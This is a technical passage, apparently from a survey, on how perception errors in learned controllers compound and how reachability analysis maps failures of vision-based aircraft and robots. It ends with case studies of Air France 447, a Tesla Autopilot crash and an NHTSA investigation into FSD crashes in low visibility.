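S limits the largest error near each training state, whereas a test report usually gives an average. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, show with a small example that no average, however low, is enough. Consider an unstable system whose state grows by 20% per step without control:

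x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k)

The controller has no memory, and its command u is minus the estimated state, plus a term that steers the system along a planned route. When the estimates are correct, each step shrinks the state to 0.2 times its previous value, apart from the planned movement, so the loop is very stable. The network is exact everywhere between −10 and 10 except at 4, where it outputs 0. It also outputs 0 at −10 and 10 and beyond them, where it has no training data.

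The system starts at 0, and the route adds 4 at the first step, 5.2 at the second and nothing afterwards.

| Step | Correct estimates | Point 4 misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.8 − 4 + 5.2 = 6 | 4.8 − 0 + 5.2 = 10 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 14.4 |

The network makes one mistake inside the interval, at step 1. The missing correction takes the system to the edge, where every estimate is 0, and from then on the state grows by 20% per step. (The formula in the paper starts this growth at the misread point, but the equations of motion start it at the edge.)

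A single point has no width, so the average error over the interval is zero, and a test on randomly chosen states would almost surely miss the fault. A real network's faults span more than a single point, but they can be very narrow. If the misread region were 0.001 wide, a test with 10,000 evenly spread images would include half an image from it on average.

Such a fault violates the slope condition by a wide margin, because an error of 4 that appears within 0.0005 of a correct estimate implies a slope of 8,000. But an engineer who estimates S from samples would notice this only by sampling inside that narrow region. The system's instability also matters. If the state kept its value instead of growing by 20%, and the route were adjusted to match, the same misreading would leave the system at 10 indefinitely.

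### Dense sampling and what it costs

Dean and Recht's remedy is to bound the error at every point of the operating region. They use a simple perception map, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the recorded positions of the training images most similar to the new one. For any one image, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ γL + σ √( log(p²√s/δ) / s )

Here γ is how much two images may differ and still count as similar, and L limits how much the position can change for a given change in the image. s is the number of similar training images, weighted by closeness, σ bounds the noise in the recorded positions, and p is the number of position coordinates. Reducing γ makes the first term smaller but leaves fewer similar images, which makes the second larger.

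To make s large everywhere, Dean and Recht drive the system to positions chosen uniformly at random. A second, noisier position sensor steers the system during this phase and supplies the recorded positions. The sampled region has to be about 1.4 times as wide as the region where the system will later operate. This gives a single error limit ε that holds, with high probability, for every image from the operating region.

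This removes the amplification because the error inside the region cannot exceed ε, however far the vehicle strays. Perception errors therefore move the vehicle by at most Gε, and it is safe if the planned route stays at least that far from the region's edge. The controller can then treat the estimates as true, and the resulting loss of performance is proportional to ε.

The difficulty is the amount of data required. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of coordinates. Halving the error takes 2^(p+4) times as much data: 32 times for one coordinate, 64 for two, and 1,024 for the six coordinates of a camera that can move and turn freely. Reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much for two coordinates and ten billion times as much for six. Dean and Recht accept this requirement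 because many control problems involve only a few coordinates.

Their simulations show how gaps in coverage can lead to failure. A drone with a downward-facing camera learned from about 2,000 images taken on circles with radii between 35 and 45 m. It successfully followed a nearly circular route that came no closer than 38 m to the centre. On a route that came within 32 m of the centre, the errors grew as the drone entered the sparsely sampled area, until it left the training region. It did not get back on course, although its perception briefly recovered.

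A simulated car failed on a route that lay entirely within the positions it had sampled. The view from a car also depends on its heading, and the training runs covered few headings at each position. Small errors turned the car to unfamiliar headings, which led to larger errors, until it left the training region. On the same route, a simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) system that kept adding new images to its database as it drove stayed on course.

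### When nobody knows the dynamics

Both analyses require linear dynamics that the engineer knows, because G follows from them, and errors that change smoothly with the state. They also cover only one environment at a time, so each new kind of weather would need its own S or ε. Recent theory has mostly examined the first of these limits in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The policy's errors are wrong actions instead of wrong estimates, but they also change the next state and therefore the next error.

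Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that not knowing the dynamics can be enough to make errors grow exponentially, even when the system is smooth and settles by itself. The proof uses two possible systems that look identical in the demonstrations, because the expert never shows how it responds to an offset in one direction. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a small offset in that direction by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second, where a is the learned response. Each expert knows its own system and picks the a that cancels the offset at once. The learner doesn't know which system it is in. Its best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the offset about 1.19 times as large at each step in either system, and 31 times as large after 20 steps.

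Both systems would settle if the controller did nothing. But copying the expert in the directions the demonstrations cover cancels an interaction that the first system needs in order to settle. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built on this pair, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in operation rose.

Their general result is that the error in operation can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. This result applies to smooth policies that have no memory and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from such demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. A designer who knew the dynamics, as Dean and colleagues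 assume, could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system.

Wider coverage also helps here. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain copying keeps errors from growing exponentially if the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) create this spread by randomly disturbing the expert's actions in some demonstrations. They record the actions the expert intended, so the data show how to recover from small deviations. For smooth dynamics, even if unknown and nonlinear, the error in operation then grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. Unlike dense sampling, the method needs data only in the directions where errors grow fastest.

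Zhang and colleagues analyse a second remedy, action chunking, for systems that settle by themselves. The policy chooses several actions from one observation and carries out all of them before observing again, which gives earlier errors time to fade. In their tests, chunking greatly improved a simulated robot arm's success at hanging up a tool, but it severely hurt the performance of a simulated running robot, which is unstable between observations.

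Real tasks may not often meet the stability assumption. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to the actions of simulated robot arms in twelve tasks and measured whether the resulting deviations grew or shrank. In most states the result was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy observe again after every step rarely made growing deviations clearly shrink. The rate also differed from state to state, so for such robots a single value of G could be too pessimistic in free space and too optimistic during contact.

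The gap between average and worst-case error recurs in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), which is about controlling a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Copying an expert's recorded runs led to exponential error growth, and training on the states the learner itself reached reduced this to polynomial growth. The training minimises the average squared error over space, but the proof has to limit the largest error anywhere in the plasma.

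These results on imitation mostly concern policies that observe the state correctly but act wrongly. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) studied errors in perception. Simulated robot arms learned to grasp objects from human demonstrations in which the measured object positions contained random noise. The policies learned to rely less on those measurements and more on the arm's position, which helps indicate where the object is in the demonstrations because the human steers towards its true position.

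In open-loop tests, one type of policy appeared to be protected against errors in the measured position of a can. At a noise level of 12 mm, it responded to a shift in that position with only 25% of the full correction. In operation, though, the policy steers the arm. If the measured position is consistently 10 mm off, the arm starts moving towards the wrong place, and its own position then seems to confirm the wrong measurement. In all 15 policies that met the test's entry conditions, a constant offset moved the grasp by more than the open-loop figure implied, and 8 of them followed the offset fully. An estimate of G from the open-loop response would therefore have been too low for all 15.

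## Mapping the failures of image-based controllers in simulation

The bounds in the previous section hold for every error function with a given slope, so a system can fail them and still work. An engineer with a good simulator can instead calculate which starting states end in failure for a particular network and steering law. Chakraborty and Bansal did this for the taxiing aircraft and for a wheeled robot that drives through offices. They then examined the images from the failing states to find out what the networks had misread.

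### One picture per state

Searching for failures by starting the simulated aircraft in many different states and watching each run wastes computation, because the simulator has to render a new picture at every step of every run, and many runs pass through almost the same states.

Chakraborty and Bansal render the view once for each state on a grid over the aircraft's three state variables. The grid has 101 values each for the offset (up to 11 m on either side of the centreline), the distance along the runway (100 to 250 m) and the heading error (up to 28° on either side). That makes 1,030,301 states, spaced 22 cm, 1.5 m and 0.56° apart. At each one, X-Plane renders the view from the wing, the network estimates the offset and heading error, and the steering law converts these estimates into a turn rate, which the program stores in a table. Later calculations can then look up the turn rate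 for any state on the grid without using the camera or the network.

The next step is to compute the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the system enters an unsafe set within a given time. For the aircraft, the unsafe set is everything 10 m or more from the centreline. Let l(x) = 10 − |d| be the distance to the nearer edge, which is negative once the aircraft has left the runway. The value V of a state is the smallest such distance between time t and the end of the run at T:

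V(x, t) = minimum of l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T

A state belongs to the tube if its value is zero or less. Suppose the estimates are perfect and the aircraft is 8 m to the right of the centreline with its nose turned 20° outwards. It drifts to 9.4 m before the steering law turns it back, so the value is 0.6 m and the starting state is safe. If it starts at 9 m with the same heading, it drifts to 10.3 m, so the value is −0.3 m and the starting state is in the tube.

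The program finds these values without simulating whole runs. At the final time, the value of each state is simply l(x). From there the program works backwards in short steps:

V(x, k) = min( l(x), V(next state, k+1) )

Each state needs only its own stored action, because the value of the next state already accounts for the rest of the run. Chakraborty and Bansal solve the continuous-time form of this rule, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, in which π(x) is the stored action:

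min( ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V ) = 0

If the aircraft will come closer to the edge later, V stays constant along its path, so the first term is zero. If it is already as close as it will get, V equals l(x), so the second term is zero.

The tube grows with the time limit, so a short limit can make a controller look safer than it is. For example, with a gain of 0.1 and a network that understates every offset beyond 5 m by 12 m, the one-dimensional vehicle from earlier steers outwards when it is more than 5 m off centre. Within one step, it leaves the runway only if it starts in the last 22 cm before the edge. Within ten steps, it leaves from anywhere beyond 6.26 m, and within twelve, from anywhere beyond 5 m. The tube then stops growing, because the estimates below 5 m are correct.

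The result is approximate because the next state usually lies between grid points, so the program has to interpolate. The program also has no information about pictures from the positions it skipped, so it could miss a fault that affects only a 5 cm wide strip between two rows of the grid.

### Failures that perfect estimates would avoid

The start at 9 m fails even with perfect estimates, so the network does not cause the failure. To separate such cases, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube for an ideal system, in which the steering law receives the true offset and heading error. Any state in the actual tube but not in the ideal one fails because of vision.

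In their maps, the ideal tube lies entirely inside the actual one. They expected this, but it isn't guaranteed. A network that overstated the offset near the edge would make the aircraft turn harder, which could prevent failure from some starting states where correct estimates would lead to it.

Most of the additional failures start near the edges of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal plotted the network's error for each offset and heading at 160 m along the runway. The errors are unusually large when the aircraft is near an edge with its nose pointing away from the centreline, because the image then shows only a small part of the runway. The region of large errors has nearly the same shape as the set of failing starts. In these states, the aircraft also has the least room and needs the strongest correction.

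The ideal tube is symmetric about the centreline, but the actual tube is larger on the right. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures more of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline, and the network estimates the position better from there.

An error map cannot replace the tube, even though errors and failures matched closely at 160 m. In their follow-up, Chakraborty and colleagues marked every state where the network's error exceeded a threshold and compared these marks with the tube. The aircraft recovered from some states with large errors. It also left the runway after starting in some states with small errors, because it later reached states where the network was wrong. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same principle to driving, with a network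 that evaluates the safety of the vehicle's planned path instead of the perception error alone.

### A painted marking and a dark centreline

At 110 m along the runway, the tube is especially large on the right-hand side for headings away from the centreline. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a morning run from one of these states and examined the images along the way. The network mistook a painted side marking for the centreline, so the aircraft steered towards it and off the runway.

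The pictures alone do not prove that the marking was the cause, because the aircraft was also in a position where the network often makes large errors. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch and repeated the run. This time the aircraft completed its task.

They also computed a tube for 9 p.m. and overlaid it on the morning tube. Starting states that lie in only one tube should fail at one time of day and succeed at the other, and simulated runs from two such states confirmed this.

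| Start | Conditions | What the camera shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m along, right side | Morning | Bright side marking | Leaves the runway |
| 110 m along, right side | Morning, marking covered | No side marking | Stays on the runway |
| 110 m along, right side | Night | Side marking too dark to mislead the network | Stays on the runway |
| 190 m along, left side | Morning | Clear centreline | Stays on the runway |
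| 190 m along, left side | Night | Centreline barely visible | Leaves the runway |

Night changes the whole image, so the successful night run alone doesn't show that the darker marking was responsible. To test this, Chakraborty and Bansal took the night image from the 110 m starting position and blended in the morning version of the marking at several strengths, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The error in the estimated offset shrank as the marking got darker.

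These tests are strong evidence that the marking caused this failure. Covering the marking changed the outcome of the run, and the blending test linked the error to the marking's brightness. But the patch test used only one starting state, and the blending test measured single estimates instead of whole runs. Finding out how many of the failures near 110 m come from the marking would require covering it at every grid point and recomputing the tube.

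The two night results also show that a single night-time accuracy score would be hard to interpret, because darkness removes a misleading feature on one stretch of the runway and a necessary one 80 m further on.

### A robot among chairs and glass doors

The second system is a wheeled robot with a circular base of 0.2 m radius. Its five state variables are its two position coordinates, heading, forward speed and turning speed. The robot has exact values for these but no map of the obstacles. A network receives a colour picture, the two speeds and the position of the goal, and outputs a waypoint, which is a nearby point to drive to next. A planner then computes a smooth path to it. The perception error here is a badly placed waypoint rather than a wrong state estimate, but it still depends on where the robot is.

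Chakraborty and Bansal computed a reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which the robot gets within 0.3 m of the goal without a collision. States outside the tube count as failures. Their grid covered part of an office with 51 × 51 positions and 21 values for each of the other variables, or about 24 million states.

Many failures start close to furniture. The robot begins to go around a table or chair but does not turn far enough, and hits the table's corner or the chair's legs. As it approaches, the obstacle fills more of the picture and hides the free space beside it, so the network has less information when the waypoint has to be most precise. When Chakraborty and Bansal moved one of the failing starts further from the chairs, the network chose a better waypoint and the robot reached the goal.

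The robot also tries to drive through gaps narrower than the 40 cm it needs, such as one between a chair and a table, and it does not reliably get through some gaps that are wide enough. A single colour picture contains no direct measurement of width. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding depth estimates to the network's inputs.

In one corridor, the robot only had to continue straight ahead, but the network placed the waypoint inside the wall on its right. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured the wall to match another one in the building, the network placed the waypoint over the floor instead. The shape of the corridor had not changed, so the colour must have contributed to the error. In another run, the robot drove into a glass door with a low wooden panel around it. Chakraborty and Bansal's explanation is that the network ignored the door because the floor was visible through the glass.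 This is less certain because they did not report a similar test for the door.

The paper does not compute an ideal tube for the robot, because it argues that the robot is fully controllable and so, with perfect vision, would fail only from states inside obstacles. But limits elsewhere in the system could also cause failures. The robot's acceleration is limited, so it may be unable to stop if it is already moving fast towards a nearby wall, and the planner could make mistakes even with perfect waypoints. The tests with a different wall colour and a different starting position are therefore better evidence about vision than the overall size of the failure region.

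### What the map costs

For the aircraft, the whole procedure took about 6.5 hours, or 23 milliseconds per grid point. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days at 6 seconds per run. They put the number of runs at about 100,000, but 67.5 days corresponds to nearly a million, roughly one per grid point. For the robot, the procedure took 6.5 days. Extrapolating from ten runs, they estimate that simulating every run would have taken 11,000 days, or 30 years.

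These comparisons are for a complete map, and finding a single fault can take much less time. When Chakraborty and Bansal searched at random, they needed an average of 145 runs to find one failure caused by the side marking, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. In the 6.5 hours that the map took, a random search would complete 3,900 runs and find this failure about 27 times.

A tester has difficulty knowing when to stop. If one run in 145 shows the fault, a test of 100 random runs has a 50% chance of missing it. Even when a run shows the fault, the tester sees only an aircraft leaving the runway and has to work out that this run failed for a different reason from the others. On the map, the marking appears as an enlarged region at one distance along the runway, and the region shrinks at night.

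Rendering pictures and running the network take up nearly all of the computing time. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied the same aircraft with bounded perception errors and solved for each tube on a grid of the same size in 2 seconds or less on a graphics card. The number of grid points is therefore the main obstacle. One more state variable with 101 values would raise the aircraft's computing time from 6.5 hours to 27 days, and a second would raise it to more than seven years.

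The robot's view depends on its position and heading but not on its speeds, so 54,621 pictures would have been enough for all 24 million states. But the network also receives the speeds, so it would still have to process each state separately.

The state must also include everything that affects the controller's next action. If another aircraft can cross the runway, the state must include its position. If the controller averages its last ten estimates, the program must track those too, because the current picture alone no longer determines the action. The method is therefore most practical for a system like this one, which has three variables, a fixed scene and a controller without memory.

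### More weather, more runways and more dimensions

Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the table of values with a neural network trained using DeepReach, a method that Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021. DeepReach trains a network to output the value of any state and penalises it wherever its outputs violate the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Chakraborty and colleagues also gave the network the time of day and the cloud condition as inputs. They studied morning, evening and night, each with clear and overcast skies, on five runways. They trained a separate network for each runway because a single one for all five did not train stably.

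The calculation took about 15 hours, including 2 hours of training. They estimated that an equivalent grid would take 19 hours, so the saving was small for this problem, but they expect it to grow with the number of dimensions. The new maps again showed the failure at the side marking and the failures at night.

Chakraborty and colleagues also showed that the evening tube resembles the morning one, although the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway in the evening. Overcast skies also make little difference, which they attribute to the picture being averaged and shrunk before it reaches the network. On some runways, centreline lights let the aircraft succeed at night from places where it fails by day.

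The maps can also help repair the network. Chakraborty and colleagues added pictures from the failing states to the original training data and trained the network further, which shrank the tube by 20%. On a runway that supplied none of the added pictures, the average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs. But the new network did worse than the old one in part of that runway's map, and some runs failed where another runway merged from the right. Engineers must therefore recompute the map after retraining a network. The pictures from failing states can also be used to train a monitor that warns of failures during operation.

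All of these results depend on the simulator. The aircraft's network learned from X-Plane pictures, so its failures in X-Plane do not come from a gap between simulated and real images. On a real runway, worn paint or wet asphalt could remove some of these failures and create others. Chakraborty and colleagues note that real measurements could replace rendered pictures, but collecting them would require putting expensive machines into dangerous states.

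A learned tube can also classify unsafe states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested DeepReach on a drone with ten state variables, too many for a grid. Depending on the setting, between 0.10% and 13.2% of simulated runs ended in a collision although DeepReach had classified the starting state as safe. The aircraft's maps have fewer dimensions and agree with the earlier grid results, which is reassuring, but larger systems have no grid solution for comparison.

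In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learned tubes for problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a safety system that takes more than 16,000 sensor values as input for a small racing car, and it worked on a physical car. But their tube contains the states from which no action can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance. An aircraft heading for the side marking would not be in this tube if a different steering command could still save it. The method produces a safer controller but does not locate the faults of an existing one.

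Other researchers keep the number of state variables small and replace the simulator's camera with a neural network that draws the picture for each state. Verification software can analyse such a network mathematically, so it can check every state in a grid cell instead of one point. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied this to a car that must brake before an obstacle. The researchers divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of small greyscale pictures, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics card. With their own generator of colour pictures, they settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

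These proofs apply to the generated pictures, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee linking these to the real camera's. Their model for the taxiing aircraft, which they tested only for picture quality, also leaves out the distance along the runway and treats its effect as variation between pictures. A side marking at 110 m could then appear in any picture, rather than staying in view along one stretch.

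*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes random variation from the image generator, so that each state always produces the same picture. This makes the generator suited to errors that repeat whenever the system returns to a state. In four benchmarks, the computed sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller than with an earlier generator that included random variation. The guarantees cover only the generated pictures, and the generator may have difficulty with cluttered scenes or large changes in lighting.

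### States that trap a system without an accident

A backward reachable tube shows which starting states lead to an accident, but not where the system stays. In the earlier example, the vehicle comes to rest at a painted stripe 6 m from the centreline. Its perception is wrong at every step, but the vehicle never reaches the edge at 10 m, so all the starting states that lead to the stripe are outside the tube and the map would show them as safe.

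The reach-avoid tube for the office robot is stricter. A robot that stops in front of a chair and stays there never reaches its goal, so its starting state counts as a failure. But the map doesn't distinguish this robot from one that collides, or from one that needs a little more time than the calculation allows. Chakraborty and Bansal's simulated aircraft runs end off the runway, so they show that wrong estimates can steer the aircraft into an accident, but not that it can stay in a misread state indefinitely.

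A method for finding lasting behaviour has to look for attractors, the states or cycles in which a system ends up. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) looks for them using recorded pictures of a machine under a fixed controller. One network compresses a short sequence of pictures into two or three numbers, and another predicts how these numbers change. The program divides the space of these numbers into cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might enter next. A group of cells that the system can circulate in but not leave is an attractor, and the cells with a path to it form its basin of attraction.

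Aladin and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a humanoid stand up. Each task has a success attractor and a failure attractor. Two of the controllers acted on images. When the method used three numbers per sequence for these controllers, 97% to 99% of the starts it assigned to success did succeed, and it identified 70% to 73% of all successful starts. The method was much less reliable with noisy images. On the humanoid task, a score combining both measures fell from 0.84 to 0.30.

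The method would need substantial changes to find a trap like the painted stripe. Before analysing the pictures, Aladin and colleagues reduce them to black-and-white outlines of the machine and remove the background, including texture and lighting. But a controller that works from a camera on an aircraft's wing uses the runway, its markings and the light.

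## Accidents in which a vehicle's own motion kept its sensors misleading

Real vehicles have also crashed after entering states that their sensors misread. Accident investigators look for causes but seldom ask whether an error sustained itself. Their findings support that explanation much more strongly in some accidents than in others.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The controllers were human pilots, and the sensor logic was a fixed rule written by engineers, not a learned network. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, describes both in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

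The stall warning is a synthetic voice that repeats "stall" when the angle of attack passes a threshold. The sensors for this angle need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle as invalid and the warning stopped. This rule prevented false alarms, and an airliner in normal flight is never that slow.

The probes that measure airspeed point forwards, but in a deep stall the air arrives from well below. At the end of the recording, just above the sea, the aircraft had a ground speed of 107 knots and was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or 108 knots. Ignoring wind, it was moving through the air at about 150 knots. But the measured speeds had repeatedly dropped below 60 knots during the descent, so the low readings came largely from the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

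| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and pilots | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the pilot raises the nose | Sounds briefly twice in the next ten seconds |
| 2:10:51 | The aircraft climbs through about 37,500 ft at an angle of attack of about 6° | Starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 2:11:45 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 ft per minute, at an angle above 40° | Stops |
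| About 2:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose and the angle decreases | Starts again |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:57 | The pilot raises the nose | Sounds, then stops |
| 2:13:52 to 2:14:02 | The pilot raises the nose | Sounds, then stops |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends | |

The first wrong airspeeds had an outside cause, probably ice crystals blocking the probes. The computers responded by disconnecting the autopilot and switching to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The ice probably also cut the first stall warnings short, because the warning threshold depends on the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), and falsely low Mach readings raised it to about 10°.

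Ice alone does not explain the stall. The BEA examined 13 other cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, for up to 3 minutes 20 seconds, and all the aircraft stayed within their flight limits. On Air France 447, ice did not make any speed display wrong for more than 61 seconds. The sensors had recovered by shortly after 2:11, when all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots, but the stall then made their readings wrong again.

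From 2:11:45 onwards, the stall warning gave the pilots the wrong feedback. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it brought the measured speed back above 60 knots and set off the warning, and raising the nose silenced it. A controller that treated silence as safety would therefore have stayed in the stall. To recover, the pilots would have had to reduce the angle of attack from around 40° to roughly 10° with the warning sounding for most of that time.

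The BEA established most of this loop. It found that the warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and that the angle of attack was above the threshold whenever the warning sounded. At least twice, the pilot appears to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose, which stopped it. The BEA also concluded that the repeated starts and stops made it harder for the captain to analyse the situation when he returned from his rest break.

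There is weaker evidence for the further claim, in the feedback reading, that the silence helped keep the aircraft stalled. No pilot mentioned the warning, so nobody knows whether the pilot at the controls was trying to silence it. The crew had also failed to respond correctly during the 54 seconds when it sounded continuously. In that time the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, moved to 13° nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. The BEA considers that it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain came back, at about the time the warning stopped. The aircraft might well have crashed even without the trap that the rule created.

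A second loop may have operated before the stall. The flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display, shows how to move the aircraft to reach a target. Before the autopilot disconnected, the target was the cruise altitude. The bars disappeared when the airspeeds became inconsistent, and at 2:10:26 they returned with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate because the pilot had raised the nose, which suggests the system had adopted the unintended climb as its target. From 2:10:47, the target was 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars indicated a slightly higher nose just before the long stall warning began. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the pilot, but could not establish that he followed them.

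After the accident, the BEA recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. It also asked for a review of when the flight director should reappear.

### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. The barrier stood in a gore, the paved wedge between a through lane and an exit lane.

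The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the probable cause of the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*: Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver did not respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too heavily on Autopilot.

Data from the car covers the last ten seconds before the crash. The car first followed another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet (25 m) behind it. About 5.9 seconds and 560 feet (170 m) before the crash, Autopilot began to steer left (CollisionWeek, *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations Todays ADAS Systems*, 2020). The system had lost the lane lines and begun to follow lines leading into the gore, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, which also summarises the NTSB's findings.

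About 3.5 seconds before impact, the system again detected a line on the right with high confidence. By then the car was near the middle of the gore, and the system was tracking the painted lines on both sides of the gore. The car continued between them and hit the crash cushion at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

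The last 3.5 seconds look like a spurious equilibrium. A gore has a line on each side, as a lane does. If a lane-keeping system takes these lines for the edges of its lane, it steers towards the middle of the gore, where the camera captures a line on each side and the measured offset is close to zero. The system may have located the lines accurately, but it mistook the space between them for a lane.

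The timing fits this explanation. The car moved from its lane to the middle of the gore in about 2.4 seconds and was still in the gore 3.5 seconds later, so it had probably stopped moving left and was holding its position.

But 3.5 seconds is too short to show that the error would have maintained itself. Nothing pushed the car away from the middle of the gore during that time, so the data do not show whether Autopilot would have steered it back. A gore also widens as the two roads separate, so on a longer one the lines might have become too far apart for the system to treat them as a lane.

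Earlier trips provide better evidence that the error depended on the place. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) reports that the driver had complained of Autopilot steering towards this area. Data from the car showed that he had corrected the steering on previous trips, so a different controller, the driver, could end the error. However, if he always took over before the car reached the middle of the gore, we cannot tell from those trips what Autopilot would have done there. The record supports the view that the error recurred at this location, but is only consistent with the error maintaining itself for a few seconds.

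### Driving into low sun

Glare depends on the direction in which the camera points. For a level camera facing along the road,

cos γ = cos h × cos(α − ψ)

where γ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the sun, h is the sun's height above the horizon, α is its compass direction and ψ is the car's heading. When γ is small, sunlight scatters inside the lens and on dirt on the windscreen, which reduces the contrast of the picture. Light from the sun can also saturate part of the image.

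If the sun is 10° above the horizon, directly over the road ahead, the angle γ between the camera's axis and the sun is 10°. A steering correction of 3° increases γ only to 10.4°, whereas a bend of 60° increases it to 60.5°, which may put the sun outside the picture. The sun moves by at most 15° per hour, or 1.25° in five minutes, during which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 9 km. On a straight road under a clear sky, the glare can therefore last for many kilometres, because a controller that keeps the car in its lane also keeps the camera pointing towards the sun.

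Glare involves weaker feedback than the Air France 447 stall, in which the wrong action preserved the misleading signal. The vehicle's motion also maintains the glare, but perception errors need not cause that motion, because even a perfect controller would hold the same heading. The practical difficulty is similar, since a system that waits for a better view may not get one until the road bends.

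The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust since October 2024. The crashes involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA began with four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more recent incidents that may be related. The analysis focuses on the software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer provide a usable picture and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert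 until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to this software in June 2024. According to its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In July 2026 the investigation was still open as an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. That month, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One concerned an internal document whose title, translated back from Chinese, is roughly "Radar saves us". Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so low sun that blinds cameras would not blind it.

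NHTSA's findings do not show that holding a lane prolonged the errors. The opening document gives no vehicle headings, sun angles or durations. It also groups glare with fog and dust, which don't disappear when a car turns. The late alerts are consistent with either a long period of poor visibility or a sudden drop in visibility.

Investigators could test part of the explanation with information they probably have. They could calculate γ, the angle between the car's heading and the sun, for each glare crash by using the time and place to find the sun's position and the road to estimate the heading. They would then need the same angle for ordinary FSD trips on similar roads, because many people drive towards a low sun when commuting. If small angles were more common in the crashes than in the ordinary trips, that would link the crashes to heading. To show that FSD's errors lasted as long as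 the car kept that heading, investigators would need FSD's logged outputs.

### What accident records leave out

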